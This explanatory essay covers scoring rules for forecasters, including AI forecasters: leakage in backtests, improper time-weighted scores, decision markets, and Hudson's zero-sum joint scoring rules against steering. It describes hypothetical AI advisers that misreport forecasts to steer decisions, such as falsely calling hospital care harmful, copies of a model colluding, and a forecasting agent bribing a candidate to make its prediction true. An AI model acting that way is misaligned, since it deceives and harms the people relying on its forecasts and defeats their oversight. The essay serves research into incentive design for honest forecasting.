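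Paleka and colleagues propose keeping a question only if every possible resolution could already have been checked by the time of the test. Because this rule depends on the scheduled deadline, the Queen Elizabeth question can't be used until 2026, although its answer has been known since 2022, and all ten early yeses in the opening example can't be used until 2036. The rule doesn't remove the bias in questions written from later news. Some researchers add altered copies of such questions that resolve the other way, but Paleka and colleagues still found many of the resulting questions too specific for anyone to have asked in advance.

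The rule also limits the test to shorter-term forecasts. Developers now release models soon after the last date covered by their training data, which leaves little time for questions to open and reach their deadlines. In Murphy's evaluation on ForecastBench, only the first three of the eight standard resolution dates (7, 30 and 90 days) had passed.

Even with well-chosen questions, a model may find the answer by searching. Search engines can restrict results by date, but web pages can be edited while keeping their stated date. One page dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Search rankings also reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" restricted to before December 2018 prominently shows the city's virology institute, which became famous only with COVID-19.

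*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a check for leaks. An AI judge flags every question where the search results seem to reveal something from after the cutoff, and the evaluators then recompute the score with the forecast set to 50% on those questions. This is deliberately cautious, because it assumes that the model had no forecasting skill on the flagged questions. But it can't correct for leaks that the judge misses, such as a ranking that doesn't appear to reveal anything.

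A model's training data may also run later than its developer states. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff as October 2023, and the model normally answered that it had no information about a meeting between Biden and Xi that year. When a prompt gave the cutoff as November, the model answered with the correct date of the meeting. Paleka and colleagues allow that this could have been a guess, since October newspapers had already discussed a visit.

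Leaks do more damage in training than in testing. A backtest with leaks may still rank models correctly if they all benefit equally, but training that rewards accuracy will reinforce any method that produces it, including inferring the answer from the settlement date. Training can also create new leaks. If a model learns from one question who won an election, it can use that to answer a later training question about who will win the primaries. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but then the model always has recent outcomes to build on and gets little practice at predicting far ahead.

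### Scores that depend on when a question settles

Some scoring rules create the same bias even when every question eventually settles. Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, another public forecasting site, averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the days a question was open. Sempere and Lawsen call this the participation-rate weighted Brier score and prove in their fifth theorem that it is not proper.

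In one example, an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now. If it doesn't happen then, it won't happen at all, but the question stays open for the rest of the year before resolving no. The forecaster reports a probability r for the first two weeks and, if the event hasn't happened, 0% for the remaining 50.

If the event happens, the question closes after two weeks, and the average penalty is (1 − r)². If it doesn't, those two weeks are only 1/26 of the average and the remaining weeks have no penalty, so the average is r²/26. The expected penalty is

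0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9r²/26.

Setting the derivative to zero gives r = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/26), or about 74%. By reporting 74% instead of the 10% it believes, the forecaster cuts its expected penalty from 0.081 to 0.026. In the earlier notation, the first two weeks have weight a = 1 if the answer is yes and b = 1/26 if it is no, so the reported odds are 26 times the true odds of 1 to 9.

The best report is t / (t + (1 − t)f), where t is the forecaster's belief and f is the fraction of the question's scheduled life covered by the early window.

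| Belief | Early window | Best report | Expected penalty if honest | Expected penalty at best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | half of the scheduled time | 75% | 0.168 | 0.150 |
| 10% | 2 of 52 weeks | 74% | 0.081 | 0.026 |
| 1% | 1 day in two years | 88% | 0.0098 | 0.0012 |

The last row corrects an error in the paper. Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86% for this case because they put 1 in the numerator where their formula calls for 0.01. For 99.86% to be the best report for a 1% belief, the question would have to stay open for almost 200 years. Their general point still holds, since the best report does approach 100% as the window shrinks, and 88% is already far from the 1% belief. They note that this distortion would have fully affected a question about a nuclear exchange within two years, asked at the start of the Cuban missile crisis.

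It is less clear whether forecasters acted on the incentive. Sempere and Lawsen give one example, a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office. The crowd's forecast started out too high, as the theory predicts, but they don't think anyone did this deliberately, and a single question is weak evidence. The company behind Good Judgment Open told them it had known of the flaw since an earlier tournament run by the US intelligence community. It had pointed the flaw out, but the other participants voted not to fix it.

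A simple fix is to divide by the scheduled length of the question instead of its actual length. In the example, the first two weeks then count for 1/26 whichever way the question resolves, and the best report is 10% again. Metaculus does this by entering a score of zero for every day between an early resolution and the scheduled close. But a forecaster who was right about an early event then gets a surprisingly small score, and enough users complained that Metaculus had to explain it.

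### Weighting and random audits

The bias from selective settlement has a more general repair. If the scorer knows a and b, and neither is zero, it can divide each score by the probability that a question with that outcome would settle. The expected score becomes

p·a·S(r, yes)/a + (1 − p)·b·S(r, no)/b = p·S(r, yes) + (1 − p)·S(r, no),

which is the ordinary expected score, so honesty is the best policy again. This is called inverse-probability weighting. The company with the faulty components would divide the scores for flawed ones by 0.8 and the scores for sound ones by 0.2.

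The repair needs accurate probabilities. If the company confirms only 10% of its sound components but divides by 0.2, a forecaster scores best by reporting twice the true odds of a flaw, which turns a 10% chance into 18%. The proof also assumes that a and b are fixed, but a forecast that influences a decision may change which outcomes are observed. And the method can't help with the claims about 2036 after one year, because b is zero and there are no noes to weight.

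With random audits, the scorer sets the probability that a claim gets checked, so it doesn't have to estimate it. Suppose checking a claim takes an expert a week, and the scorer has time to check only one in twenty. The scorer collects all the forecasts, picks the claims to check at random, and multiplies each of their scores by 20. It has to pick them after collecting the forecasts, because otherwise the forecaster could find out which claims will be checked and put effort into only those.

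With a uniform audit rate, a and b are equal, so each honest report would still be best without the weighting. The weighting matters when audit rates differ between questions. If the scorer checks half of the claims that are easy to check and a twentieth of those that are hard to check, an unweighted total counts each easy-to-check claim ten times as heavily, and a model trained on that total will tend to improve on those claims.

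In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) proposed an early version, which he called an audit lottery, for betting markets on scientific questions. Suppose a market holds $10, the judge charges $5, and the rules allow at most 10% of the money to be spent on judging. The $10 is then gambled at fair odds for a one-in-five chance of $50. If the gamble wins, every bet is worth five times as much and 10% of the pot pays the judge. If it loses, all the bets are worthless and no ruling is needed. Multiplying the stakes by five offsets the one-in-five chance of a ruling, so the expected value of a bet stays the same apart from the judge's fee.

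The traders face more risk, and Hanson suggests that they could insure against it by betting on the other side of the lottery. The equivalent for a forecaster is a noisier score. If a fraction π of the claims get checked, the variance of a single weighted score is E[S²]/π − (E[S])², compared with E[S²] − (E[S])² under full checking. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.09 on questions about events with a 10% chance of happening. Over 1,000 such questions, the standard error of the average score is 0.008 if the scorer checks them all and 0.036 if it checks 5%. At 5%, an improvement like the 0.021 that Turtel and colleagues achieved would be hard to distinguish from noise.

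To get the standard error back down to 0.008, the scorer would need about 22,700 forecasts and would have to check some 1,130 of them, slightly more than the original thousand. So random audits don't reduce the number of checks needed to measure how good a forecaster is. They do give the forecaster a reason to be honest on all 22,700 claims, for roughly the work of checking 1,000. This suits an operator who needs many answers and can wait longer to learn how good the forecaster is.

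### Deadlines too distant to matter

Even an audit can't check a claim about 2036 before 2036, and a forecaster may not care about a score that arrives so late. Sempere and Lawsen quote one of the top 1% of forecasters on CSET-Foretell, who was commenting on whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. The forecaster wrote that a yes would soon earn many points, but a no was probably five years away, and the points wouldn't matter by then.

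Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that this kind of impatience makes a proper score improper whenever an event can come true early but can't be ruled out early. The reason is again a difference in weights, since an early yes counts for more than a later no. If a forecaster values points in the first year twice as much as later ones, its best report on one of the claims about 2036 is 36% instead of 30%. If it ignores everything after the first year, its best report is 100%. A model gets no reward from questions that resolve after its training ends, so a one-year training run has the same effect as ignoring everything after the first year.

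Hoga and Lehmann looked for this on Metaculus, whose scores already account for early resolution. They compared 775 events with a fixed date, such as elections, with 798 that could resolve early, but only by happening, and followed 202 forecasters who had predicted many of both kinds. Their forecasts were close to accurate for fixed-date events but too high for the others. Where those other events happened 70% of the time, the average forecast was about 79%. Adjusting for differences in topic barely changed the result.

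The pattern is convincing but the explanation is less so, because forecasters might simply expect change too soon. Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts are too low when a question asks whether something will *not* happen, which they think a cognitive bias could hardly produce. This rules out a habit of leaning towards yes, but forecasters who overestimate the pace of change would also give "no change" too low a probability. The evidence therefore doesn't separate impatience from ordinary error, though an experiment that varied only the date of payment would.

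Of the remedies they consider, Hoga and Lehmann prefer giving all rewards on one fixed date, so that a question resolving yes early doesn't bring an earlier reward. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, but if the date is far off, the forecaster has little reason to make an effort. The alternative is to make later rewards larger, which requires knowing how impatient the forecaster is.

Prediction markets do something similar by paying interest. A trader who buys a contract at 50 cents and thinks it is worth 60 expects to earn ten cents whether it settles tomorrow or in five years, and over five years the money could earn more elsewhere. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, therefore now pay interest on open positions. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, tested the idea on markets of simulated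 traders run by language models. Moving settlement from four days away to two years away cut the share of wealth the traders put into the market from 75% to 17%, and interest brought it back to 62%. The delay also made prices less accurate by 0.72 percentage points, and interest removed about 83% of that loss. A study of real trades had found a much larger loss, between 4.7 and 10.9 points. The simulated traders may well be more rational than real ones, so the simulation is better evidence that interest helps than of how large the problem is.

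A scorer can also avoid the wait by scoring forecasts against a proxy for the outcome. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski et al.) shows how to do this with a suitable proxy, and finds that the method is competitive with ordinary scoring when there are few questions. Forecasters scored this way have an incentive to predict the proxy, so how well the method works depends on how good the proxy is.

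Lehmann suggests asking for a probability for each year instead of one for the whole period. His example is the US Geological Survey's 2008 forecast of the chance of large earthquakes in California over 30 years. In 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck an area where the survey had put the chance of one above magnitude 6.7 at under 10%. Nobody can fairly score that forecast until 2038, but yearly probabilities would have let people check the forecast for every area after each year.

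For the claims about 2036, the forecaster would say 10% for the first year. A year later, all 100 claims would have an answer for that year, ten yes and ninety no, but the forecasts for later years would still be untested. A good first-year score is some evidence about those forecasts, but Paleka and colleagues warn that success at short range may not carry over to long range.

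## Can a forecaster steer which of its predictions is put to the test?

In the previous section's examples, the forecast did not affect whether a question was resolved. That changes when someone uses forecasts to decide what to do. A decision maker can ask for conditional forecasts, which predict what will follow from each available action, and then take the action that looks best. Only the forecast for that action is scored, and the others go untested, like the guardrail's warnings in the first section.

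Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of a hospital deciding whether a certain type of patient should get extra care. Without it 90% of these patients die, and with it 20%. If the forecaster reports both numbers honestly, the hospital gives the care and the forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.16. If it instead claims that 95% would die even with extra care, the care appears harmful and the hospital withholds it. Only the accurate forecast for patients without care is then scored, so the forecaster's expected score improves to 0.09. Withholding the care causes 70 more deaths per 100 patients, and because no patient receives it, the false forecast is never tested.

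### Why one forecaster is not enough

The standard example comes from Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). A decision maker wants a project to succeed. Action one gives it a 50% chance and action two a 25% chance. The forecaster knows both probabilities and receives the logarithmic score, where higher is better.

| Forecast for action one | Forecast for action two | Action taken | Chance of success | Expected score |
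|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | one | 50% | −0.693 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | two | 25% | −0.562 |

The forecaster gains 0.131 by disparaging the better action, and the decision maker loses half of the chance of success.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this steering when a single forecaster advises someone who always takes the action that looks best. A rule is symmetric if swapping the names of the outcomes leaves the scores unchanged. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both symmetric, so a forecaster that gave 80% to what happened earns the same score whether that was a success or a failure. Symmetric rules cannot achieve even the fairly modest goal of quasi-strict properness, which requires that the decision maker ends up with the best action, the forecaster loses by misreporting that action's prospects, and the forecaster doesn't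 gain by lying about the other actions.

With two outcomes, an honest forecaster's expected score under any strictly proper rule is a strictly convex function of the true probability. If the rule is also symmetric, the expected score is the same at p and 1 − p (25% and 75%, for example), so it is lowest at 50%. The forecaster therefore prefers a project with a 25% chance of success to one with a 50% chance, while the decision maker prefers the opposite.

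An asymmetric rule can avoid the theorem's conclusion, but its designer has to specify how good each outcome is. That is simple for one project that succeeds or fails. For an AI system advising on actions with thousands of possible consequences, the designer has to write down what people value, which Hudson notes is a notoriously hard part of AI alignment.

### Traders in decision markets have the same incentive

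Hanson proposed using markets to guide decisions. In a decision market, traders bet on what would follow from each action, the decision maker takes the action with the best price, and the market's operator voids all bets on the other actions.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a manager who uses a decision market to choose which of two developers to hire. Market prices imply a 60% chance that developer A will finish on time and an 80% chance that developer B will. One trader believes the right numbers are 70% and 80%. Traders are paid for improving on the previous forecast, so this trader can profit only by correcting the price for A, and only if the manager hires A. The trader therefore raises the price for A to 70% and pushes the price for B below that, so the manager hires A. The bets on B are void, so the trader loses nothing on them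 and is paid for the correction to A.

In this case, the trader steers the decision towards the action where it knows more than the market does, and predictability plays no part. This also matters for Hudson's remedy. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes basing real decisions on such markets as generally hard, and cites Othman and Sandholm's finding that a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision may profit from causing a worse one.

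### Taking every action some of the time

Chen and colleagues restore the incentive for honesty by making the decision partly random. Every action must have some chance of being chosen, and the scorer divides each score by the probability with which the chosen action was selected, which is the weighting from the previous section.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose the decision maker takes the better-looking action 99% of the time and the other action 1% of the time. After the division, the forecaster's expected score is the sum of its expected scores on both forecasts, which is −1.255 if it is honest. This sum doesn't depend on which action looks better, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision. If it understates action one's chances as before, the sum falls to −1.479.

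They also prove that a scoring rule can make honesty strictly best for every expert only if every action has a nonzero chance of being taken. If two experts disagree only about an action that the decision maker will never take, no outcome can show which of them is right. Whichever expert expects the lower score could then give the other's report and do at least as well.

Payments are divided by the chance of the action taken, so the less likely a bad action is, the more the manager pays when it happens. Suppose the manager pays $1,000 per point of improvement in the logarithmic score, and the market for developer A opened at 50% and closed at 60%. Before the division, the manager would owe at most $182 on A. With a budget of $10,000, the manager must therefore hire A at least 1.8% of the time, even if B is clearly better. With a budget of $1,000, the minimum is 18%. As the chance of hiring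 A approaches zero, the possible loss grows without limit. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that passes this risk to a third party, though the manager still has to hire the slower developer occasionally.

Chen and colleagues admit that the manager's promise to do so is "simply not credible". The problem is worse with dangerous actions, because if everyone knows that an operator will never take an action that looks catastrophic, a forecaster can block any action by calling it catastrophic. Hudson adds that the decision maker may not know the exact chance of each action, and that developers who train a forecaster this way need enough data for the rare actions to occur. Giving an action a one-in-a-billion chance protects honesty in theory, but the action would almost certainly not be taken in a training run of a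 million decisions.

### Paying the forecaster for good results

The decision maker could instead give the forecaster a stake in the result, as a firm does when it pays a consultant in shares. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) identifies every payment rule under which one expert will recommend the best action and make an honest prediction about it.

One of the simplest asks the expert for a recommendation and for its expected value, m. If the decision maker ends up with value y, the expert receives

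m·y − m²/2.

The expert in effect buys m shares that each pay y, for a total price of m²/2. Each further share costs more than the last, so the expert buys until the next one costs as much as it expects a share to pay, which reveals that expectation. If the recommended action is worth v on average, the best report is m = v and the expected payment is v²/2. (This assumes that values are positive.) With success worth 1 and failure worth 0, the expert expects 0.125 from action one and 0.031 from action two, so it now wants the decision maker to choose action one. For two outcomes, the payment is half the difference between a bonus of 1 for success and the Brier score. A bonus of this kind gave the forecaster in the first section a reason to bring about a yes, and here it gives the expert a reason to favor success, which the decision maker also wants.

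Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a rule can strictly reward honesty about the best action and its expected value, but not about the spread of possible results or the probability of any particular one. If it rewarded accuracy on those details, the expert would favour actions whose outcomes are easy to predict. Suppose the best action leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes and a bad action has a certain outcome. A version of the Brier score where higher is better gives an honest expert 0.1 for the good action and 1 for the bad one. A decision maker who wants to know the chance of a disaster, and not only the average result, therefore can't rely on this method.

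With several experts, the decision maker also has to forbid short-selling, since an expert that profits when the project fails has a reason to give bad advice.

Hudson's main objection is that somebody has to assign a value to the result. In *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a forum post on the same work, Hudson argues that stating human values completely in advance would already solve much of the alignment problem. If people judge the result afterwards, the AI has a reason to bribe, threaten or deceive them, which is a serious problem if the system is capable. But judging afterwards only requires valuing the one result that occurred, while Hudson's own method requires the decision maker to compare forecasts covering every possible result. Hudson says in the comments that comparing such forecasts becomes difficult at around ten outcomes, sometimes fewer.

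A decision maker with two forecasters could also divide the work. One recommends an action and is paid in shares. The other then predicts the action's outcome and receives an ordinary proper score. The second forecaster can't influence a choice that has already been made, so it has a reason to be honest about the full range of outcomes. The two forecasters don't need to have the same information. Someone must still value the result, but the design is a useful baseline for judging more elaborate ones.

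### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's method needs no judgement of how good the result was. The decision maker asks two or more forecasters for conditional forecasts and scores each one by how far it beats its rivals. If there are n forecasters, forecaster i receives

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, o) − (1/(n − 1)) · Σ s(pⱼ, o), summed over its rivals j.

Here pᵢ is forecaster i's forecast for the action the decision maker took, o is the outcome, and s is any symmetric, strictly proper score where higher is better. Metaculus' peer score has the same form.

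A forecaster controls only the first term. Once the action is fixed, this term is an ordinary proper score, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. If the forecasters have the same information, a more predictable action raises both terms equally, so a forecaster gains nothing by steering towards it. This doesn't contradict Othman and Sandholm's theorem, which is about a single forecaster.

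Removing the reason to steer isn't enough to produce a good decision, because two forecasters that tell the same lie both score zero. Hudson therefore makes the decision maker optimistic, so that when forecasts for an action differ, only the most favourable one counts. The table shows what happens to two forecasters, A and B, in Othman and Sandholm's example. Any forecast not listed there is honest.

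| Reports | Action taken | A's expected score | B's expected score | What B could gain by switching to honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | one | 0 | 0 | – |
| A gives action one 20% | one | −0.223 | +0.223 | – |
| Both give action one 20% | two | 0 | 0 | 0.223 |
| A gives action two 60% | two | −0.253 | +0.253 | – |
| Both give action two 60% | two | 0 | 0 | 0.253 |

In the third row, B can report the true 50% for action one. The optimistic decision maker believes B and takes action one, and A loses for having understated its probability. In the last row, B can report the true 25% for action two. The decision maker still chooses action two because of A's exaggerated forecast, and A loses for having exaggerated.

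Hudson's Theorem 2 extends this to any number of actions and outcomes. If all forecasters know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and every forecaster reports honestly on that action. In an equilibrium, no forecaster can improve its score by changing only its own report.

The proof starts from the fact that every forecaster's expected score is zero in equilibrium. With two forecasters, either can guarantee zero by copying the other, and since their scores add up to zero, neither can expect more. So if a forecaster could expect a positive score by changing its report, the reports are not an equilibrium. If someone makes an action look better than the best action really is, the decision maker takes an exaggerated action, and a rival can report the truth about it without changing the choice and expect a positive score. If someone makes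 the best action look worse than it is, a rival can get that action chosen by reporting the truth, and again expect a positive score. The only remaining possibility is that everyone is honest about the best action and no other action looks better.

A decision maker may be reluctant to act on the most favourable forecast when advisers disagree. Hudson shows that averaging the forecasts also works with two forecasters, under a mild consistency condition on the decision maker's preferences. With more than two, averaging can fail. If thirty forecasters all give action one 20% and one of them switches to 100%, the average rises only to 22.7%, which is still below the average for action two. No forecaster can profit by correcting the error, so it persists. Hudson proves that picking one forecaster at random and following its advice works with any number of forecasters.

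Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only the zero-sum form can achieve all this. The only thing that can be added to a forecaster's score is a term that depends on its rivals' reports. *Safe Predictive Agents* adds the condition that the rule must strictly reward honesty about whichever action the decision maker takes, since otherwise one could alter the rule in situations that never arise in equilibrium. Hudson concludes that AI developers are unlikely to create this incentive for honesty by accident. An AI adviser trained only for accuracy would have the same incentive as the forecaster in the hospital.

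### What the experiments showed

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight numbers describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences used the forecasts to compute each action's expected value, then chose by softmax, which makes actions with higher expected value more likely but gives every action some chance.

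Hudson deliberately made steering easy to learn. A training step normally adjusts a model to make its forecasts more accurate. Hudson's training steps also accounted for how changing the forecasts would change the decision maker's choice. If Dₐ is the chance that action a is chosen and sₐ is the expected score if a is chosen, the model's overall expected score is the sum of Dₐ·sₐ. Training can raise this sum through better forecasting, which improves the scores sₐ, or through steering, which shifts the chances Dₐ towards actions that already score well.

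The first experiment compared plain training with two zero-sum versions. In the "exact" version, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. The other version used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to produce two slightly different forecasts from the same model.

| Training | Accuracy on the actions taken | Accuracy across all actions | Value to the decision maker |
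|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | rose the most | rose, then fell sharply | levelled off early, at a lower level |
| Zero-sum, exact copy | rose | rose | kept rising |
| Zero-sum, dropout | rose | rose | kept rising |

The plain model was the best of the three when judged only by the forecasts that could be checked. Its steering also reinforced itself, because as its forecast for an action got worse, it gained more from keeping that action from being chosen and so had less chance of learning to predict it.

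The second experiment started with a model that had already learned to steer. Hudson compared the same two zero-sum versions with a simpler treatment, in which training ignored how the forecasts affected the decision. The exact version behaved almost identically to the simpler treatment. This matches the algebra, in which subtracting the copy's score removes the part of the update that rewards steering and keeps the part that rewards accuracy.

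The dropout version removed steering faster and ended with better forecasts and decisions. Its advantage was statistically significant over the simpler treatment but not over the exact version. It is not entirely clear why it did better. In the preprint, Hudson (2024) guessed that it led the decision maker to try a wider range of actions. The published paper suggests instead that small differences between the forecasts give the more accurate forecaster a reason to get an action chosen.

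These results support the claim that zero-sum scoring removes a pressure to steer where one exists. They don't show how often ordinary training creates that pressure, since Hudson built it in. They also don't test the theorem's central case, a decision maker who always takes the best action, because softmax gives every action some chance of being chosen. However, Hudson ran a check in which actions of below-median value were never chosen, and found no major change. Hudson calls for tests in more complex environments, ideally with real data.

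### When one forecaster knows more

The theorem assumes that all forecasters know the same things, and it easily fails when they don't. Suppose B knows nothing and gives both actions a 50% chance, and the decision maker averages the forecasts. If A is honest, the averages are 50% for action one and 37.5% for action two, so the decision maker takes action one and A expects to score zero. If A instead gives action one only 20%, its average falls to 35%, so the decision maker takes action two and A expects to gain 0.131, the same gain as in the original example. Subtracting B's score doesn't reduce A's incentive to misreport, because B gets the same score whichever action is taken.

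When a rival is ignorant about only some actions, the better-informed forecaster has an incentive to steer towards the actions its rival understands least, as in the hiring market. Optimism, which means going by the most favourable forecast, can make this worse. In the example above, an optimistic decision maker would use B's 50% forecast for action two and couldn't tell that action apart from action one. More generally, if forecasters make honest random errors, an optimistic decision maker favours the actions that somebody has overestimated.

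Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that works when forecasters have private information, and is now sceptical that one exists. The obstacle is that the decision to take an action carries information. If the decision maker takes an action only when some forecaster is enthusiastic about it, then a forecaster should report how the action would turn out given that enthusiasm, which may differ from what it currently believes. Hudson conjectures that forecasters who publish their forecasts over several rounds would end up sharing what they know. However, a forecaster might mislead its rivals in early rounds to benefit from their mistakes later. Chen and colleagues warn about the same tactic in markets.

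The dropout experiment is mildly reassuring, since two slightly different forecasters did not become dishonest. But random noise within one model makes the forecasters differ much less than they would if one had read a file that the other had not.

### Copies that think alike

Using two copies of the same model gives both forecasters the same information, but their incentive to be honest then depends on how each copy reasons about the other. The theorem treats a rival's report as fixed. An AI system that follows causal decision theory would do the same, because it considers only what its own choice causes. A system might instead notice that its copy will do whatever it does. Their reports will then always match and both will score zero, so it has no reason to prefer an honest forecast to a false one. Hudson regards ensuring that a model reasons causally as an open problem.

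The copies can't raise their joint score by colluding, because it is always zero. But they could collude to influence the decision, since two copies probably share any preferences about it. Suppose both prefer action two, and both give action one 24%, just under the 25% for action two. Either could gain 0.158 points by telling the truth about action one, but then action one would be chosen. If getting action two is worth more than 0.158 points to each copy, both will keep reporting 24%.

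*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies a single expert who has a stake in the decision their forecast informs. In one example, a mayor uses a rain forecast to choose between holding a ceremony in the park and holding it in a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. If the mayor knows what the forecaster stands to gain, the mayor can adjust the forecaster's payment to cancel it out. If the mayor knows this only roughly, adjusting the payment no longer guarantees honesty, but it can limit how far the forecaster will stray from it and how much the mayor will lose. This second case seems the relevant one for AI systems, because nobody can yet list their preferences with much confidence.

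### Forecasts for the actions not taken

Even when the theorem holds, it guarantees strict honesty only about the action taken. A forecaster that lies about another action loses nothing unless the lie is inaccurate enough for a rival to exploit. The rival must make that action look best while still forecasting it more accurately than the liar did.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, action two has a 25% chance of success, and the decision maker correctly takes action one. A rival would have to give action two slightly over 50% for it to be chosen. Under the logarithmic score, that forecast beats a lying forecaster's only if the liar gave action two less than about 8%, so the liar can give any forecast between about 8% and 50% without being punished. Under the Brier score, this range extends down to 0%.

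This is good enough if the decision maker only wants to pick an action. It is not enough if the forecasts for rejected actions are also used for something else, such as training another AI system. It partly works for the guardrail from the first section. If one forecaster falsely called a safe and useful action dangerous, a well-informed rival could gain by contradicting it. But when the guardrail rightly blocks an action, its estimate of the danger could still be very inaccurate.

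Hudson offers two ways to strengthen the incentive for honesty. The decision maker could deliberately take an action on which the forecasters disagree, whenever there is one. In theory, this makes honesty about every action strictly best, but even the slightest noise in the forecasts could lead to a terrible choice. A more practical option is to randomise only among actions that the decision maker would find acceptable if they knew the true probabilities. Under some fairly natural conditions on how the randomising works, forecasters then have to be honest about each of these actions. Unlike the method of Chen and colleagues, this never requires giving catastrophic actions a chance of being chosen.

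A reader of *Safe Predictive Agents* asked whether the method could also fix how a logical inductor makes decisions. A logical inductor is a theoretical reasoner whose beliefs are the prices in a market of simple trading programs. Hudson thought the method could work there with minor changes. Another commenter agreed that giving each trader an equally informed rival would remove one reason to manipulate prices, but pointed out that the prices for untaken actions would still be left over from earlier trading, and nothing would keep them accurate.

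### Forecasters that can do more than forecast

Another reader asked about forecasters that can also act on the world. If everybody expects Bob to win an election, one forecaster could predict that Alice will win and bribe Bob to drop out. Hudson agreed that this strategy would work, but replied that a predictive model can only predict by default. This is less reassuring when the forecaster is an agent that can browse the web, send messages or spend money.

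Zero-sum scoring makes such a bribe more attractive. Suppose everyone gives Bob 90%, and a bribe would let one forecaster give Alice 99% and be right. Under the plain logarithmic score, the forecaster's expected score rises by about 0.31, from −0.325 to −0.010. Under zero-sum scoring it rises by 2.29, about seven times as much, because the forecaster also gains from its rivals' low scores. Hudson told a different commenter that forecasters have no reason to make the world less predictable, since that hurts all of them equally. This is true when no forecaster expects the disturbance, but a forecaster that arranges one itself is not hurt like the others.

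A forecaster that can only forecast may still have some influence over outcomes if the actions are loosely described. Hudson imagines a diner who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. A pessimistic forecast might lead the diner to order something cheap, which changes how the meal turns out. More detailed options leave less room for this, and the decision maker doesn't have to compare them all. Hudson shows that a decision maker who repeatedly asks which half of the remaining options to keep can find the best of a million in about twenty comparisons, while preserving the forecaster's incentive to be honest. However, even a diner who has already chosen the restaurant and the dish may enjoy the meal less after reading that it will disappoint.

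## Can a forecaster make its own prediction come true?

In the previous section, forecasts changed events only by swaying one decision maker, who picked from a list of actions. A performative prediction can also change events by influencing anyone who reads it. For example, a forecast that a candidate is sure to win can keep that candidate's supporters at home.

Suppose the newspaper from the first section prints its AI's probability q that a certain bank will suffer a run, and the true chance then becomes

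f(q) = 0.15 + 0.25q.

Each extra percentage point in the forecast frightens enough depositors to raise the true chance by a quarter of a point. If the newspaper prints 60%, the true chance is 30%, whereas if it prints 20%, the true chance is also 20%. A forecast of 20% is therefore the fixed point, the only forecast that is still accurate after readers have reacted to it. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because a fixed point matches what the forecaster believes after accounting for its own influence.

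A forecaster that minimizes its expected Brier score won't report 20%. As in the first section, that expected score is a penalty for inaccuracy plus a penalty for the event's unpredictability, but now the report affects both.

| Forecast | True chance of a run | Inaccuracy, (q − f)² | Unpredictability, f(1 − f) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| 19% | 19.75% | 0.0001 | 0.1585 | 0.1586 |
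| 5% | 16.25% | 0.0127 | 0.1361 | 0.1488 |
| 0% | 15% | 0.0225 | 0.1275 | 0.1500 |

The best report is 5%, and readers who trust it face more than three times the risk they were told about. The false forecast at least makes a run less likely. But for a weaker bank, with f(q) = 0.60 + 0.25q and a fixed point of 80%, the best report is 95%, which raises the chance of a run to almost 84%.

### Why the best report is rarely a fixed point

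Moving the forecast from 20% to 19% loses the forecaster about 0.00006 in accuracy and gains it 0.0015 in predictability, about 27 times as much. The loss is the square of the error, so it is very small for a small step away from the fixed point, while the gain is roughly proportional to the step. Under the Brier score, a fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% can be the best report only if it is exactly 50% or if small changes in the forecast around it don't affect the event's probability.

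Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem. For every such rule and every probability between 0% and 100%, there is a situation in which that probability is the only fixed point but another report scores better. They also show that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best report is a fixed point between 0% and 100% is zero.

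How far the best report strays depends on the scoring rule. Let G(r) be the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief r, where higher is better. Oesterheld and colleagues' bound, written for a yes-or-no question, is

|r − f(r)| ≤ |f′(r)| · |G′(r)| / G″(r).

The error is at most the forecast's influence times the slope of the honest score, divided by that score's curvature. For the Brier score, this bound equals the influence times the report's distance from 50%. In the newspaper example it is 0.25 × 45 points, or 11.25 points, which is exactly the error in the table. The logarithmic score produces a smaller error here because it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Under that score, the forecaster reports about 13% when the true chance is 18%, and with an influence of 0.25 the error can never exceed about 5.6 points.

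If raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the true chance by half a point or more, the best report under the Brier score is normally 0% or 100%. For example, if a forecast of q makes the true chance of a run f(q) = 0.10 + 0.50q, the fixed point is still 20%, but the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 0%, even though the run then has a 10% chance of happening.

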